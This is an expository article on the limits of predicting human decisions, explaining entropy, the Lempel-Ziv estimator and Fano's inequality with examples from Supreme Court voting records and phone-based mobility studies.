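# How predictable human decisions are: entropy limits, stable attitudes and noise

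## What it means for a decision to be predictable

The predictability of a decision is how well someone with a given set of information can tell in advance what a person or group will choose. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, use the word for the highest accuracy that any prediction method could reach. Work on better methods may raise accuracy if existing ones fall far short of this limit, but it will add little if they are already close to it, even when their accuracy is low.

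The US Supreme Court is a convenient place to study predictability. Its nine justices vote publicly on the same question in each case, the Court hears arguments in about sixty cases a year, and the record goes back decades. People disagree about why the justices vote as they do. In a May 2026 poll of 1,001 American adults, 48% said the justices act mainly on the law and 52% said mainly on politics, a difference within the poll's margin of error (Marquette Law School, 2026).

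### How the Court votes

A U.S. Supreme Court term begins on the first Monday in October and usually runs until late June or early July, according to the Court's *The Court and Its Procedures*. Most cases review another court's decision. The petitioner is the party that asked the Court to hear the case, and the respondent is the other side. Four justices must agree to take a case, and Justia's *Stages of a Supreme Court Case* notes that they may be more willing when lower courts have disagreed or the issue matters nationally. The Harvard Law Review's annual tally, *The Statistics* (2025), lists 68 grants out of 4,021 petitions for the term that began in October 2024. Because the record consists mostly of cases that at least four justices chose to hear, a justice's predictability in those cases may not carry over to ordinary litigation.

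The selection also seems to tilt the results toward petitioners. In that term the Court issued full opinions in 59 cases that had come to it by petition, reversing the lower court in 31, vacating (setting aside) the judgment in 13 and affirming in 15. If reversals and vacated judgments both count as wins for the petitioner, which is roughly right, petitioners won 75% of the time. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts the historical figure at 66% or more and mentions one theory for it, that the justices have more to gain from overturning a decision than from upholding it.

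The majority decides the case, and a justice who would have decided it differently dissents. A justice who agrees with the result but not the reasoning can concur only in the judgment, so "unanimous" can mean that every justice joined the opinion or just that nobody dissented. *The Statistics* uses the first definition and counts 19 of 58 decisions in the October 2024 term as unanimous. In six more, nobody dissented but at least one justice objected to the reasoning. The news site SCOTUSblog puts the unanimous share for the same term at 42%, close to the share of decisions without a dissent. The second definition is better for predicting votes, because the forecaster is trying to predict which side each justice takes, not the reasoning.

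The Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* covers 57 argued cases that ended in a written opinion. Twenty-three were decided 9–0, and two more had no dissent but fewer than nine justices taking part. Seven were 8–1, two were 7–2, sixteen were 6–3 and seven were 5–4. In a 5–4 case, one justice changing sides would change the winner. Six different groups of five justices decided the previous term's eight 5–4 cases.

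Case totals for a Supreme Court term vary slightly by source. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*, counts 59 cases heard in the October 2025 term, while Feldman uses 56 signed decisions. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, complains that almost everybody stops counting at an arbitrary point in the summer. Studies of argued cases leave out more than that, because they exclude the emergency docket, where the Court rules on urgent applications, usually without oral argument. Vladeck counts 133 emergency rulings by the full Court, more than twice the number of argued cases, and describes the divisions in them as uniformly ideological.

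A record of which justices vote together builds up only while the same people serve, and each new justice starts with no record alongside the other eight. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined in 2022. Stanton (2026), in *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity*, reported on November 4, 2026 that Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas, the two older conservatives whose retirement some Republicans had hoped for, were both still on the Court. The same nine have therefore completed four terms together, or about 240 argued cases. That is a long run for the Court but a small sample for studying voting patterns, because nine two-way votes can combine in 512 ways. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, studied periods of unchanged membership between 1953 and 2004 and used only the first 150 suitable cases of each, because few periods had more.

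### Law or attitudes

In the scholarly debate, a legalist explains a justice's votes purely by the law, and an attitudinalist purely by the justice's personal attitudes. Commentary on the term that ended in June 2026 divided in much the same way. In Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* (2026), Nancy Gertner wrote that when the current Court overturns precedent, the same six justices nearly always vote against the same three. Her colleague Laurence Tribe counted 13 decisions in which all the Republican appointees voted against all the Democratic ones, up from six the term before.

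A Manhattan Institute commentator took the opposite view in City Journal, writing that the justices "are looking at legal issues". The commentator cited 25 unanimous decisions out of 56, plus 11 cases in which three or four Republican appointees dissented. KRDO reported a similar defense from Justice Neil Gorsuch, who said that nine people appointed by five presidents agree unanimously in about 40% of cases, on questions that had divided the lower courts. Richard Re, also at Harvard, thinks the Court is very conservative and has substantially checked a conservative president.

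These counts cannot settle the matter. Thirteen of the 57 cases, or 23%, were decided by party-line votes, so a division into two fixed camps does not explain most of the cases. But a justice with strong attitudes will still join a unanimous decision when the case is one-sided enough, so the unanimous cases do not refute the attitudinalists.

Stable attitudes are also sometimes confused with political ones. When measuring votes, a stable attitude is any lasting disposition that pushes a person's choices the same way across many cases, whether it is party loyalty or a theory of interpretation. The City Journal article explains the majority's behavior by its originalism and textualism, which means reading the Constitution according to its original public meaning and statutes according to their plain words. That approach is a stable attitude too, so evidence that stable attitudes drive the votes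 would not show that politics drives them.

### Entropy

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about an outcome. For a choice X whose options x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. Take a committee member who votes yes nine times in ten. The entropy of the next vote is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), which comes to 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. Most of that comes from the rare no, because a no is so much more surprising.

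Without other information, the best policy is to guess yes every time, which is right 90% of the time. Guessing no in a random 10% of cases, to match the member's own rate, would be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The best accuracy here is the probability of the more likely answer, but with a long history of choices, getting from entropy to accuracy takes an extra step.

By the same calculation, if petitioners win 75% of the Court's cases, the entropy of the outcome is about 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Someone who knows only which party asked for review can predict three in four cases correctly, even though the outcome still has more than four-fifths of the uncertainty of a coin toss.

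How predictable a justice's votes appear depends on how they are recorded. Suppose a justice always votes for the conservative side, and the conservative side is the petitioner in half the cases. If the analyst records votes as for or against the petitioner, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo do, the votes look as random as fair coin flips. The same votes have zero entropy if the analyst records them as liberal or conservative.

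Conditional entropy deals with this by making the forecaster's knowledge explicit. If Y is what the forecaster knows, the uncertainty left about X is

H(X | Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y)

H(X | Y) is the average of the entropies of X given each value of Y, weighted by how often each value occurs. For the justice above, X is the vote for or against the petitioner and Y is which party is the conservative one. H(X) is one bit and H(X | Y) is zero.

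Real pairs of justices fall in between. In the October 2025 term, Jackson was on the same side as Sonia Sotomayor in 94% of the decisions they both took part in, and on the same side as Thomas in 52%, by the Supreme Court Report's count. Suppose we guess Jackson's vote from a single colleague's, and that the pair agree equally often whichever way the colleague votes. Knowing Sotomayor's vote leaves 0.33 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a 94/6 split. Knowing Thomas's leaves almost exactly one bit, the entropy of a 52/48 split. (If agreement depends on how the colleague votes, the true figures can only be lower.) One term is a small sample, and the calculation doesn't show why Jackson and Sotomayor agree. They might share attitudes, read the cases alike or persuade each other.

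### Predictable to whom?

A claim that a justice is predictable is incomplete unless it includes what the forecaster knows. This is commonly the justice's past choices, the other justices' votes in the same case, or the case file. The file includes briefs from both sides and often, according to U.S. Courts, briefs from the government or from outside groups with an interest in the result.

How predictable a decision is depends heavily on what information the predictor has. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo built a model that predicts one Supreme Court justice's vote from the other eight votes in the case and the Court's earlier record. It uses no information about the law or the facts, and it got 83% of votes right. They cite earlier work in which legal experts got 67.9% right and models using features of the case got 66.7%, but they warn that the comparison is not straightforward, and the figures come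 from different sets of cases. The experts were also forecasting, and nobody has the other eight votes before the decision comes out. Those votes carry a lot of information about the case, since eight people have just read the file and given their answer, so the model's higher score doesn't show that the content of cases hardly matters.

A justice can be easy for one forecaster to predict and hard for another. The experts found Justice John Paul Stevens the easiest to predict, but he was relatively hard for the model to predict because he did not vote consistently with the same colleagues for most of his career.

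Extra information never increases entropy on average, but it can mislead in a particular case. Feldman gives three examples from oral argument, the public hearing at which justices question the lawyers. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, on voting rights, the questions indicated the broad direction of the ruling. In *Trump v. Barbara*, on birthright citizenship, they indicated the winner but not who would be in the majority. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, reporters expected the Court to let police keep using warrants for the phone-location data of everyone near a crime scene. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location records was a search, a result one account called somewhat surprising.

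### Four reasons why votes vary

Stable attitudes are one reason why votes differ from justice to justice and from case to case. The facts of a case, the wording of a statute or a binding precedent can also move the votes of justices who otherwise disagree. A justice may also have a lasting reaction to a particular kind of case that does not fit their general leaning. Votes also vary because of occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgment of the same case at different times, for reasons that should not matter.

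| Source of variation | Does it affect colleagues in the same case? | Does it affect the justice's other cases? | Would it recur if the justice judged the case afresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable attitude | Only those who share it | Yes, across many | Yes |
| Case factor | Usually | Only where the factor is present | Yes |
| Lasting reaction to a kind of case | Not in general | Only in cases of that kind | Yes |
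| Occasion noise | Not in general | No | No |

Gorsuch may be an example of a lasting reaction. He is a conservative appointee, but in three of the eight 5–4 decisions of the October 2024 term he joined Chief Justice John Roberts and the three Democratic appointees in the majority. The cases concerned a deadline for leaving the country, a prisoner's right to a jury and the length of a criminal sentence. His votes would fit a settled wariness of government power over individuals, but three cases are far too few to establish it, and the law in each may have favored the individual.

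Guimerà and Sales-Pardo cite findings that a case's position within a session affects judges' decisions, which would be an example of occasion noise. If the findings are right, judges can decide the same case differently depending on when it comes up. The findings don't establish how large any such effect is at the Supreme Court, where the justices have months to think.

Analysts often estimate a justice's attitude from the voting record and call the remaining variation "case-specific noise". This usually combines the effects of case factors with occasion noise. Suppose two justices each vote for the conservative side 90% of the time. The first votes for the liberal side only when the text of the statute plainly favors it, which is roughly what a legalist hopes judges do. The second does so at random, on days of tiredness or bad temper. An analyst with only the voting records would calculate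 0.47 bits of entropy for each justice and report the same amount of noise for both. If the analyst also had the case files, the first justice's entropy would fall to zero, while the second's would stay at 0.47 bits.

A forecaster's failure to predict a vote is not evidence of occasion noise. In a study of the Supreme Court's 2002 term that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo cite, experts got the winner wrong in 34.7% of the unanimous decisions. Occasion noise is unlikely to have pushed all nine justices the same way. More likely, something in those cases moved all nine, and the experts missed it or misjudged its weight.

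To separate the two cleanly, the justices would have to decide the same cases again without remembering the first time, which does not happen at the Court. It heard *Callais* twice, but both hearings came before the decision, and the justices already knew the case at the second. Colleagues' votes can sometimes substitute for a second hearing, as they do in the unanimous cases, but they help much less when one justice dissents alone. Thomas was the only dissenter three times in the October 2025 term, and the vote count cannot show whether those dissents reflected a considered view of the cases or an off day.

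## Estimating the best possible accuracy from one person's past choices

An estimate of the best accuracy that a person's past choices allow has to account for the order of those choices as well as how often the person picked each option. For example, someone who alternates strictly between two cafés goes to each half the time, so a prediction based only on the totals would be right half the time. Knowing which café the person visited last is enough to predict the next one with certainty.

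The usual method comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010), a study of where mobile phone users were from hour to hour. The analyst writes the behaviour as a sequence of symbols, estimates the sequence's entropy rate, and converts that rate into an upper limit on prediction accuracy. *On Predictability of Time Series* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2018) lists later applications to stock prices, shopping visits, health records and the internet addresses behind cyberattacks.

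### Writing behaviour as symbols

Each symbol stands for one option from a finite list. For a phone user, it might stand for the nearest phone tower, and for a judge, it might be P for the petitioner or R for the respondent.

The analyst also has to decide when a new symbol begins. A night at home is a long run of H's if each hour gets a symbol, but a single H if only moves do. In a study of which people came near each other, Xu, Yin and colleagues collapsed repeated symbols in this second way, so that BBBBCCCDCCCCBB became BCDCB. An hourly sequence is usually easier to predict because people are often still where they were an hour earlier, but it mixes the question of how long someone will stay with that of where they will go next.

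The size of the options also matters, since it is easier to predict which district someone is in than which building. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a survey by Xu and colleagues, describes a GPS study in which the ceiling rose from about 90% to 93% as the squares on the map grew. The ceiling therefore depends on how we record the behaviour, just as the entropy of a justice's votes depended on whether we recorded them by party or by ideology.

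### Three entropies

Suppose someone's last eight stops were HWGHWGHW, where H is home, W is work and G is the gym. We can calculate three entropies from this record, each using more of it than the one before.

The random entropy uses only the number of options, N, and treats them all as equally likely. It equals log₂ N, which is 1.58 bits for three places.

The frequency-only entropy also uses how often the person chose each option. The person chose home and work three times each and the gym twice, so the formula −Σ p log₂ p gives 1.56 bits. This is barely lower than the 1.58 bits for three equally likely options, because the person divides the stops almost evenly.

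The entropy rate also uses the order. It is the average uncertainty about the next choice given all the earlier ones:

S = lim (n → ∞) H(Xₙ | X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ₋₁)

If the person keeps to this cycle forever, the entropy rate is zero. Once you know the last stop, you know the next one.

Extra information never raises entropy on average, so the entropy rate can't exceed the frequency-only entropy, which can't exceed the random entropy. Raising 2 to the power of any of these entropies gives the equivalent number of equally likely options. Six bits corresponds to 64 equally likely places, and 0.8 bits to 1.74.

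Each entropy can also be converted into a ceiling on accuracy. *The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability* describes the frequency-only ceiling as the accuracy of a forecaster who draws places at random in their known proportions. This description understates the ceiling, which also applies to a forecaster who always names the most common place, a strategy at least as accurate as drawing at random.

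### The Lempel-Ziv estimator

The entropy rate is hard to calculate directly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Three places allow 6,561 different sequences of eight stops, and nobody's record is long enough to show how often each one occurs. The Lempel-Ziv estimator, which takes its name from a method of compressing files, avoids the problem by measuring how soon new stretches of the sequence repeat old ones. *Predictability of social interactions* (2013) writes it as

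S ≈ n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ)

Here n is the length of the sequence, and Λᵢ is one more than the length of the longest stretch starting at position i that also appears unbroken before position i. Near the end of the sequence, everything that remains may have appeared before. Xu, Yin and colleagues tested several ways of handling this case and found that the same rule works best, which sets Λᵢ to the length of what remains plus one.

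This is the calculation for HWGHWGHW:

| Position | What remains from here | Longest stretch that appeared earlier | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HWGHWGHW | none | 1 |
| 2 | WGHWGHW | none | 1 |
| 3 | GHWGHW | none | 1 |
| 4 | HWGHW | HWG | 4 |
| 5 | WGHW | WGH | 4 |
| 6 | GHW | GHW | 4 |
| 7 | HW | HW | 3 |
| 8 | W | W | 2 |

The last column adds up to 20, and log₂ 8 is 3, so the estimate is 8 × 3 / 20 = 1.2 bits. This is below the frequency-only figure of 1.56 bits, so the estimate reflects some of the order in the sequence. But it is still far above the true value, which is zero for someone who never breaks the cycle. With a longer record of the same cycle, the estimate falls to 0.36 bits at 64 stops and 0.04 bits at 1,024.

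If the eight stops are shuffled into WHHGWWGH, the values of Λ become 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2. They add up to 13, so the estimate is 1.85 bits. The true entropy rate for three options can't exceed 1.58 bits, so eight symbols are too few for a reliable estimate.

Impossible values like this are a useful warning with real data. In *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility*, Smith, Wieser and colleagues started with GPS records from 182 people. They discarded anyone whose estimate exceeded the theoretical maximum or was still clearly drifting as the record grew, which left 42 people.

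A rough argument shows why the formula works. If a sequence has an entropy rate of S bits, there are about 2^(SL) likely stretches of length L. A record of n symbols contains about n stretches of each length, so a new stretch has probably appeared before if 2^(SL) is smaller than n. Repeats are therefore about (log₂ n)/S symbols long. Measuring their average length and solving for S gives the formula. A person with strong routines produces long repeats, and so a low estimate of S.

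The estimate approaches the true entropy rate as the record grows, if the person's habits stay the same and the record is representative of them. Someone who changes jobs halfway through has two sets of habits, and the estimator treats them as one. Getting enough data on a judge would take a long career, but the same problem arises if the judge's views drift over those decades.

Another mistake is to use the wrong logarithm base. The estimator needs log₂ if the rest of the calculation is in bits, but some researchers have used the natural logarithm, and the survey by Xu and colleagues prints the formula that way. This lowers the entropy by about 31% and makes people look more predictable than they are. Xu, Yin and colleagues measured the effect on 22 people at a university in Bucharest, using each person's sequence of encounters with others. The average ceiling on accuracy was 39% when the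 logarithms matched and 63% when they didn't.

### From entropy to a ceiling

The last step uses Fano's inequality, which relates the uncertainty about an outcome to the chance of guessing it wrong. alexxthiery's *Information Theory* credits it to Robert Fano, who apparently derived it in the 1950s while teaching a PhD seminar at MIT, and explains it as a series of questions, which is probably the easiest way to see why it holds.

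Suppose a person has N options and, after a particular history of choices, the most likely option has probability P. The best forecaster predicts that option and is right with probability P.

Now suppose that someone who knows the outcome reveals it in two stages:

1. They say whether the forecaster was right. The uncertainty about this is H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1−P) log₂(1−P), the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability P.
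2. If the forecaster was right, nothing is left to learn. If the forecaster was wrong, which happens with probability 1−P, the person chose one of the other N−1 options. The uncertainty about which one is at most log₂(N−1), and it reaches that value only if they are all equally likely.

The total uncertainty after this history is therefore at most

F(P) = H(P) + (1−P) log₂(N−1)

Weissman, Alkan and colleagues prove the inequality formally in the same way in *Lecture 12*, and Smith and colleagues describe an equivalent step slightly differently. The step keeps the probability P of the most likely option and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other N − 1 options. This cannot lower the entropy, and the entropy of the new distribution depends only on P and N.

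This covers one history, but P differs from one history to the next. Let Π be the average of P over all histories, which is the best accuracy anyone could achieve overall. Because F is concave (its graph bends downward), the average of F(P) is at most F(Π). The entropy rate S is therefore at most F(Π).

F also falls steadily as accuracy rises, from log₂ N when the forecaster can do no better than chance to zero when the forecaster is always right. Let the ceiling be the value of P that solves

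S = H(P) + (1−P) log₂(N−1)

If the best possible accuracy were higher than this ceiling, F(Π) would be lower than S, which the inequality rules out. So the solution is an upper bound on the accuracy of any method. P has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by trial and error.

If the entropy rate is 0.8 bits and there are 64 options, log₂ 63 is 5.98 and the equation gives a maximum accuracy of about 93%. H(P), the uncertainty about whether the forecaster is right, accounts for 0.37 bits, and the uncertainty about the true location after a wrong guess accounts for the other 0.43. With two options, a wrong guess reveals the answer, so the second term is zero (log₂ 1 = 0). H(P) must then account for all 0.8 bits, and the maximum accuracy is only about 76%.

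At a fixed entropy, having more options makes someone more predictable. Each miss among 64 options can account for up to six more bits of uncertainty, so a few misses are enough to make up the total, while with two options it takes many more. Entropy is therefore not directly comparable as a measure of predictability between decisions with different numbers of options, and 0.8 bits is a lot of uncertainty for a yes-or-no vote.

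The ceiling can also be well above the accuracy any forecaster could reach. If a person has two options, and their next choice is a coin toss after 80% of histories and certain after the other 20%, the entropy rate is again 0.8 bits and the ceiling is again 76%. But the best possible forecaster gets half of the coin tosses and all of the certain choices right, which is 60%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from averaging over histories. Something similar could easily happen with a judge who finds some cases obvious and others close.

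*On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) derives a lower bound from the same entropy. If an entropy of S bits is equivalent to 2^S equally likely options, the best forecaster should be right at least 1/2^S of the time, or 57% for 0.8 bits. From an entropy of 0.8 bits, we can infer only that the best accuracy lies between 57% and 93% with 64 options, or between 57% and 76% with two.

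There are two objections to using Fano's inequality to estimate the best possible accuracy for recommendations, where the task is to predict the next item a user will choose. The first is that the estimate depends on N, the number of items the user could choose, which has no clear value because it could cover the whole catalogue or just a shortlist. The second is that the inequality overestimates the best possible accuracy when behaviour is hard to predict.

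The ceiling is harder to estimate for unpredictable behaviour, partly because the curve relating it to entropy is steepest there. With ten options and completely random choices, the entropy is 3.32 bits and the ceiling is 10%. If the estimate is just 2% too low, at 3.25 bits, the ceiling doubles to about 21%. With 64 options and an entropy of 0.8 bits, by contrast, a 10% error in the entropy moves the ceiling by less than one percentage point. Xu, Yin and colleagues found that the Lempel-Ziv estimator is also least accurate for highly random sequences. At least for errors in the entropy estimate, a high ceiling is therefore much more trustworthy than a low one.

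### Song and colleagues' phone users

Song and colleagues sampled 50,000 users from three months of billing records covering about 10 million anonymous phone users. Each user in the sample had visited the areas of more than two phone towers and averaged at least one call every two hours. The researchers coded each user's location as one symbol per hour. Each symbol stood for a tower, which served an area of about three square kilometres.

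The phone company recorded a location only when someone used the phone, and people tend to make calls in bursts separated by long silences, so about 70% of a typical user's hours had no location. Leaving those hours out would have broken up the routines the estimator has to detect.

To correct for missing hours, Song and colleagues studied how the entropy changes as the share of missing hours grows, then extended the trend back to zero missing hours. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) explain their own version in more detail in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*. They delete more and more hours from a person's record and, at each level, divide the entropy rate by the frequency-only entropy. They then fit a curve to these ratios and use it to estimate the ratio with nothing missing, which gives them a corrected entropy rate.

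Song and colleagues tested their correction on 100 users with a location for every hour and found that it worked well when less than 80% of the hours were missing. They dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps, leaving 45,000. When Ikanovic and Mollgaard tested the correction on 47 people with complete GPS records, it came within 10% of the true entropy only if no more than half the record was missing. Song and colleagues' typical user was missing more than that. As we saw, a 10% error makes little difference to a ceiling this high, so only a much larger error would change it substantially.

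The random entropy was typically about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely towers, while the entropy rate was typically 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two. The worked example above uses these values. The accuracy ceilings for individual users clustered tightly around 93%, and none was below 80%.

Song and colleagues were most surprised by how little the ceiling varied. Beyond a typical range of about ten kilometres, the distance users travelled made almost no difference, although they had expected users who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres to be harder to predict than those who stayed within a few kilometres of home. They also found no differences by age or gender, and only insignificant ones by language group or between town and country.

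Converting entropy rates into accuracy ceilings accounts for some of this uniformity. Song and colleagues show the movements of one user who visited 22 towers and another who visited 76. If both had an entropy rate of 0.8 bits, their ceilings would be about 91% and 93%. Once someone has a couple of dozen options, adding more barely changes the ceiling for a given entropy rate. But the conversion doesn't explain why so many people with such different lives had similarly low entropy rates.

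Actual predictions might fall short of the ceiling, so Song and colleagues also tested a very simple rule. They divided the week into 168 hours and, for each user, found the tower that person was near most often in each hour. If someone had been near tower 1 on ten Mondays between 8 and 9 a.m., near tower 2 on two and near tower 3 on one, the rule would predict tower 1 for that hour every Monday. On average, the rule was right about 70% of the time. Its accuracy rose to about 90% at night, when most people are at home, and was lowest between noon and 1 p.m. and between 6 and 7 p.m., when people are on the move.

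The rule ignores where the person was an hour earlier, so a better method should be more accurate. Song and colleagues treat 70% as a lower bound on the best possible accuracy and 93% as the upper bound. The lower figure is probably slightly too high, because they chose each hour's usual tower from the same weeks they used to test the rule. Three months has only 13 Mondays, so with 70% of hours missing, a typical user would have about four known locations for each hour of the week.

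Song and colleagues left it to others to build better methods. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues studied 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and estimated a ceiling of 88% on prediction accuracy. They then tested Markov chains, which predict the next place from what has usually followed the current place or the last few places. These were 87% accurate for what the researchers call stationary trajectories and 95% accurate for non-stationary ones. The results suggest that fairly simple methods can get close to the limit, although the figures can't all describe the same people and the same task, because 95% is above the overall ceiling.

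### What the order of places adds

The frequency-only ceiling varied widely among Song and colleagues' users but was most often about 30%. This is the limit for a forecaster who knows what share of the time a person spends at each tower, but not when or in what order they visit. The ceiling is not much use because a typical user in their data spent about 60% of the time at their two most visited towers, so always guessing the most visited one would already be right at least about 30% of the time.

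The difference between 30% and 93% comes from the order in which a user visits places. Shuffling the user's hourly locations would leave the total time at each place unchanged but remove most of the predictability. In the real record, a person who is home at 2 a.m. is usually still home at 3 a.m., and a morning at work follows a night at home. Although people visit dozens of places, only one or two are likely at any given moment.

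"Routine" here includes staying in the same place, which accounts for much of the predictability of the next hour, as Ikanovic and Mollgaard showed. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* uses sequences of moves, where order matters much less than in the hourly data. The frequency-only entropy was about 6 bits in every dataset and the entropy rate about 5, so knowing the order reduced the equivalent number of equally likely places from about 64 to about 32.

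The order of visits can also matter less when visit counts alone already predict well. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, Lu and colleagues' models were correct about 80% of the time in day-to-day prediction using only how often each person visited each place. Adding the current place raised this to above 90%, and adding earlier places helped little. In that population, most of the predictability came from people's strong preference for a few places. The gap between 30% and 93% therefore applies to hourly tower records in one country's phone data, and isn't a general measure of how much human behaviour depends on routine.

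The 93% figure is also disputed. Smith and colleagues calculate a ceiling 11 to 24 percentage points lower for GPS data grouped into squares of about 100 metres, after excluding places that a person couldn't reach in one step. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* argues that the Lempel-Ziv estimator misses some long-range patterns.

Even a correct ceiling applies only to forecasters who have the same information as the estimate. *A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge* describes a case like a postal round in which one address always comes up at the same time, with a different address each time in between. A forecaster with a clock can predict the regular address perfectly, but an entropy rate calculated from the list of addresses doesn't include the time. *Predictability of social interactions* includes a second sequence by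 treating each pair of symbols as a single symbol, estimating the entropy rate of the pairs, and subtracting the entropy rate of the second sequence alone. If the pairs are places and times, the result is the conditional entropy of the place given the time.

The order of past choices is much less likely to help predict a Supreme Court justice's votes than a person's location. Someone who is at home now will probably be at home in an hour, but a justice's vote for the petitioner in a tax case is little help in predicting the next vote, which may be on a search warrant. If the order adds nothing, the entropy rate equals the frequency-only entropy. A justice who sides with the petitioner 70% of the time would then have an entropy rate of 0.88 bits and an accuracy ceiling of exactly 70%, which anyone could reach by guessing "petitioner" every time. To do better, a forecaster would need information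 beyond the justice's past votes.

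## Checking whether an estimated limit is real

An estimated ceiling on accuracy can be too low or too high. If it is too low, a good enough forecaster will beat it, which proves the calculation was wrong. A ceiling that is too high is harder to catch, because forecasters who fall short of it may be using poor methods. Even a correct ceiling can mislead if most of the predictability comes from something trivial, as it does for hourly location data.

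### Staying in the same place

Ikanovic and Mollgaard measured how much of an hourly ceiling comes from people staying put. They used GPS records from 604 people in the Copenhagen Networks Study, most of them students, and tested a rule that always guesses "still in the same place". With one-hour slots and squares 1.7 km wide, chosen to match Song and colleagues' study of phone users, the rule was right 88.3% of the time and the ceiling was 95.5%. Knowing all of a person's past movements could therefore improve on this rule, which ignores their habits, by only about seven percentage points.

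The figures also depend on how often the analyst records the person's location. For squares 400 metres wide, the same rule was right about 70% of the time with four-hour slots and 91% with 15-minute slots. Ikanovic and Mollgaard conjecture that both the rule's accuracy and the ceiling approach 100% as the slots get shorter or the squares get larger. If they are right, an analyst could bring the ceiling as close to 100% as they liked by measuring more often, without learning anything new about the person.

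To remove this effect, they identified the places where each person had spent at least an hour in total and recorded each stay as a single symbol, however long it lasted. The ceiling for predicting the next place was only 71.1%. A Markov chain that predicted the place the person had most often gone to from their current place was right 39.8% of the time. Another group defined places much more loosely in the same data and got a ceiling of 68%, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on how places are defined. As in the phone study, the distance people travelled made no difference. People who effectively chose between more places were harder to predict, though the correlation was modest (−0.26).

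The gap between 39.8% and 71.1% is hard to interpret. The Markov chain uses only the current stop, so a better method might close much of the gap, but the estimated limit might also be too high.

For Supreme Court decisions, the equivalent of guessing "still in the same place" is guessing that the petitioner will win. That guess would have been right in about 75% of cases in the October 2024 term, so a ceiling of 80% would be only about five percentage points higher.

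### Options that are not really available

A ceiling can be too high because the analyst has counted too many options. Fano's inequality allows for the case where all the other N − 1 options are equally likely when the forecaster is wrong. With location data, N is usually the number of places the person has ever visited, most of which may be out of reach within one time slot.

Smith and colleagues replace N with a smaller number. For each place in a person's record, they count the different places the person went to next, and they use the largest count. At a fixed entropy, reducing N lowers the estimated limit on predictability.

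Reducing the number of options lowers the ceiling more when the person is less predictable. Going from 64 options to 10 lowers it from 93% to only 90% at an entropy of 0.8 bits, but from 65% to 35% at 3 bits. Smith and colleagues analysed only the parts of the record in which people were on a journey, which leaves out the long stays that keep entropy low. This probably helps explain why their correction was as large as 11 to 24 points. In their survey, Xu and colleagues report that the correction exceeded 30 points in some settings.

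The corrected ceiling could be too low, because a short record won't include every move a person could make and may therefore undercount the reachable places. None of this matters for a vote between two parties, because N is two and both options are always available.

### Forecasters who beat the ceiling

In *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues tested recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running memory of earlier steps. The networks beat the estimated ceiling in all three of their datasets:

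| Where the data came from | People | Months | Estimated ceiling | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 100 | 15 | 50% | 72% |
| Lake Geneva | 191 | 24 | 65% | 72% |
| Beijing | 182 | 36 | 43% | 66% |

Fano's inequality is a theorem, so no forecaster can exceed an accuracy ceiling calculated from the true entropy rate without extra information. When a forecaster exceeds an estimated ceiling, the most likely explanation is that the entropy estimate was too high.

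A short record is the simplest reason for an estimated limit to be too low. In the earlier example, a person cycled through home, work and the gym, always in that order, and the Lempel-Ziv estimator gave 1.2 bits after eight stops. With three options, this implies a ceiling of 69% on prediction accuracy, although anyone who noticed the cycle would be right every time. After 64 stops, the estimated ceiling is still only 94%.

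Changing habits have a similar effect. Suppose someone spends 30 nights at address A, moves house, and spends the next 30 at address B. The estimator gives 0.69 bits for the 60 nights, which implies a ceiling of 81%. But guessing "same as last night" is right 58 times out of 59, or 98% of the time. The estimator has no earlier examples of B when the person moves, while the simple rule is wrong only on the first night there.

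Kulkarni and colleagues themselves mainly blame long-range dependence, meaning that what someone did long ago still helps to predict what they will do next. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one stop reduces uncertainty about another, on average. In a simple Markov chain, mutual information falls exponentially as the stops get further apart in the sequence. In all three datasets it fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of the separation.

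The Lempel-Ziv estimator picks up these connections poorly because it looks only for unbroken repeats. If someone follows last month's routine exactly except for one detour, the detour ends the match and the estimator starts a new one. Kulkarni and colleagues found that most matches in their data were only one or two stops long. A network that retains information from before the detour can still use the rest of the routine.

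But long-range dependence may not explain the whole gap. Kulkarni and colleagues calculated one ceiling for each dataset, but they measured accuracy for each person and then averaged it. Pooling many people can add uncertainty that a forecaster following one known person doesn't face. A fairer test would compare each person's ceiling with the accuracy for that same person.

Lu and colleagues' study of phone users in Côte d'Ivoire seems more reassuring, because their Markov chains came within a percentage point of the 88% ceiling for stationary trajectories. The best possible accuracy is at least what those chains achieved, so the estimated ceiling can't be much higher than the true limit.

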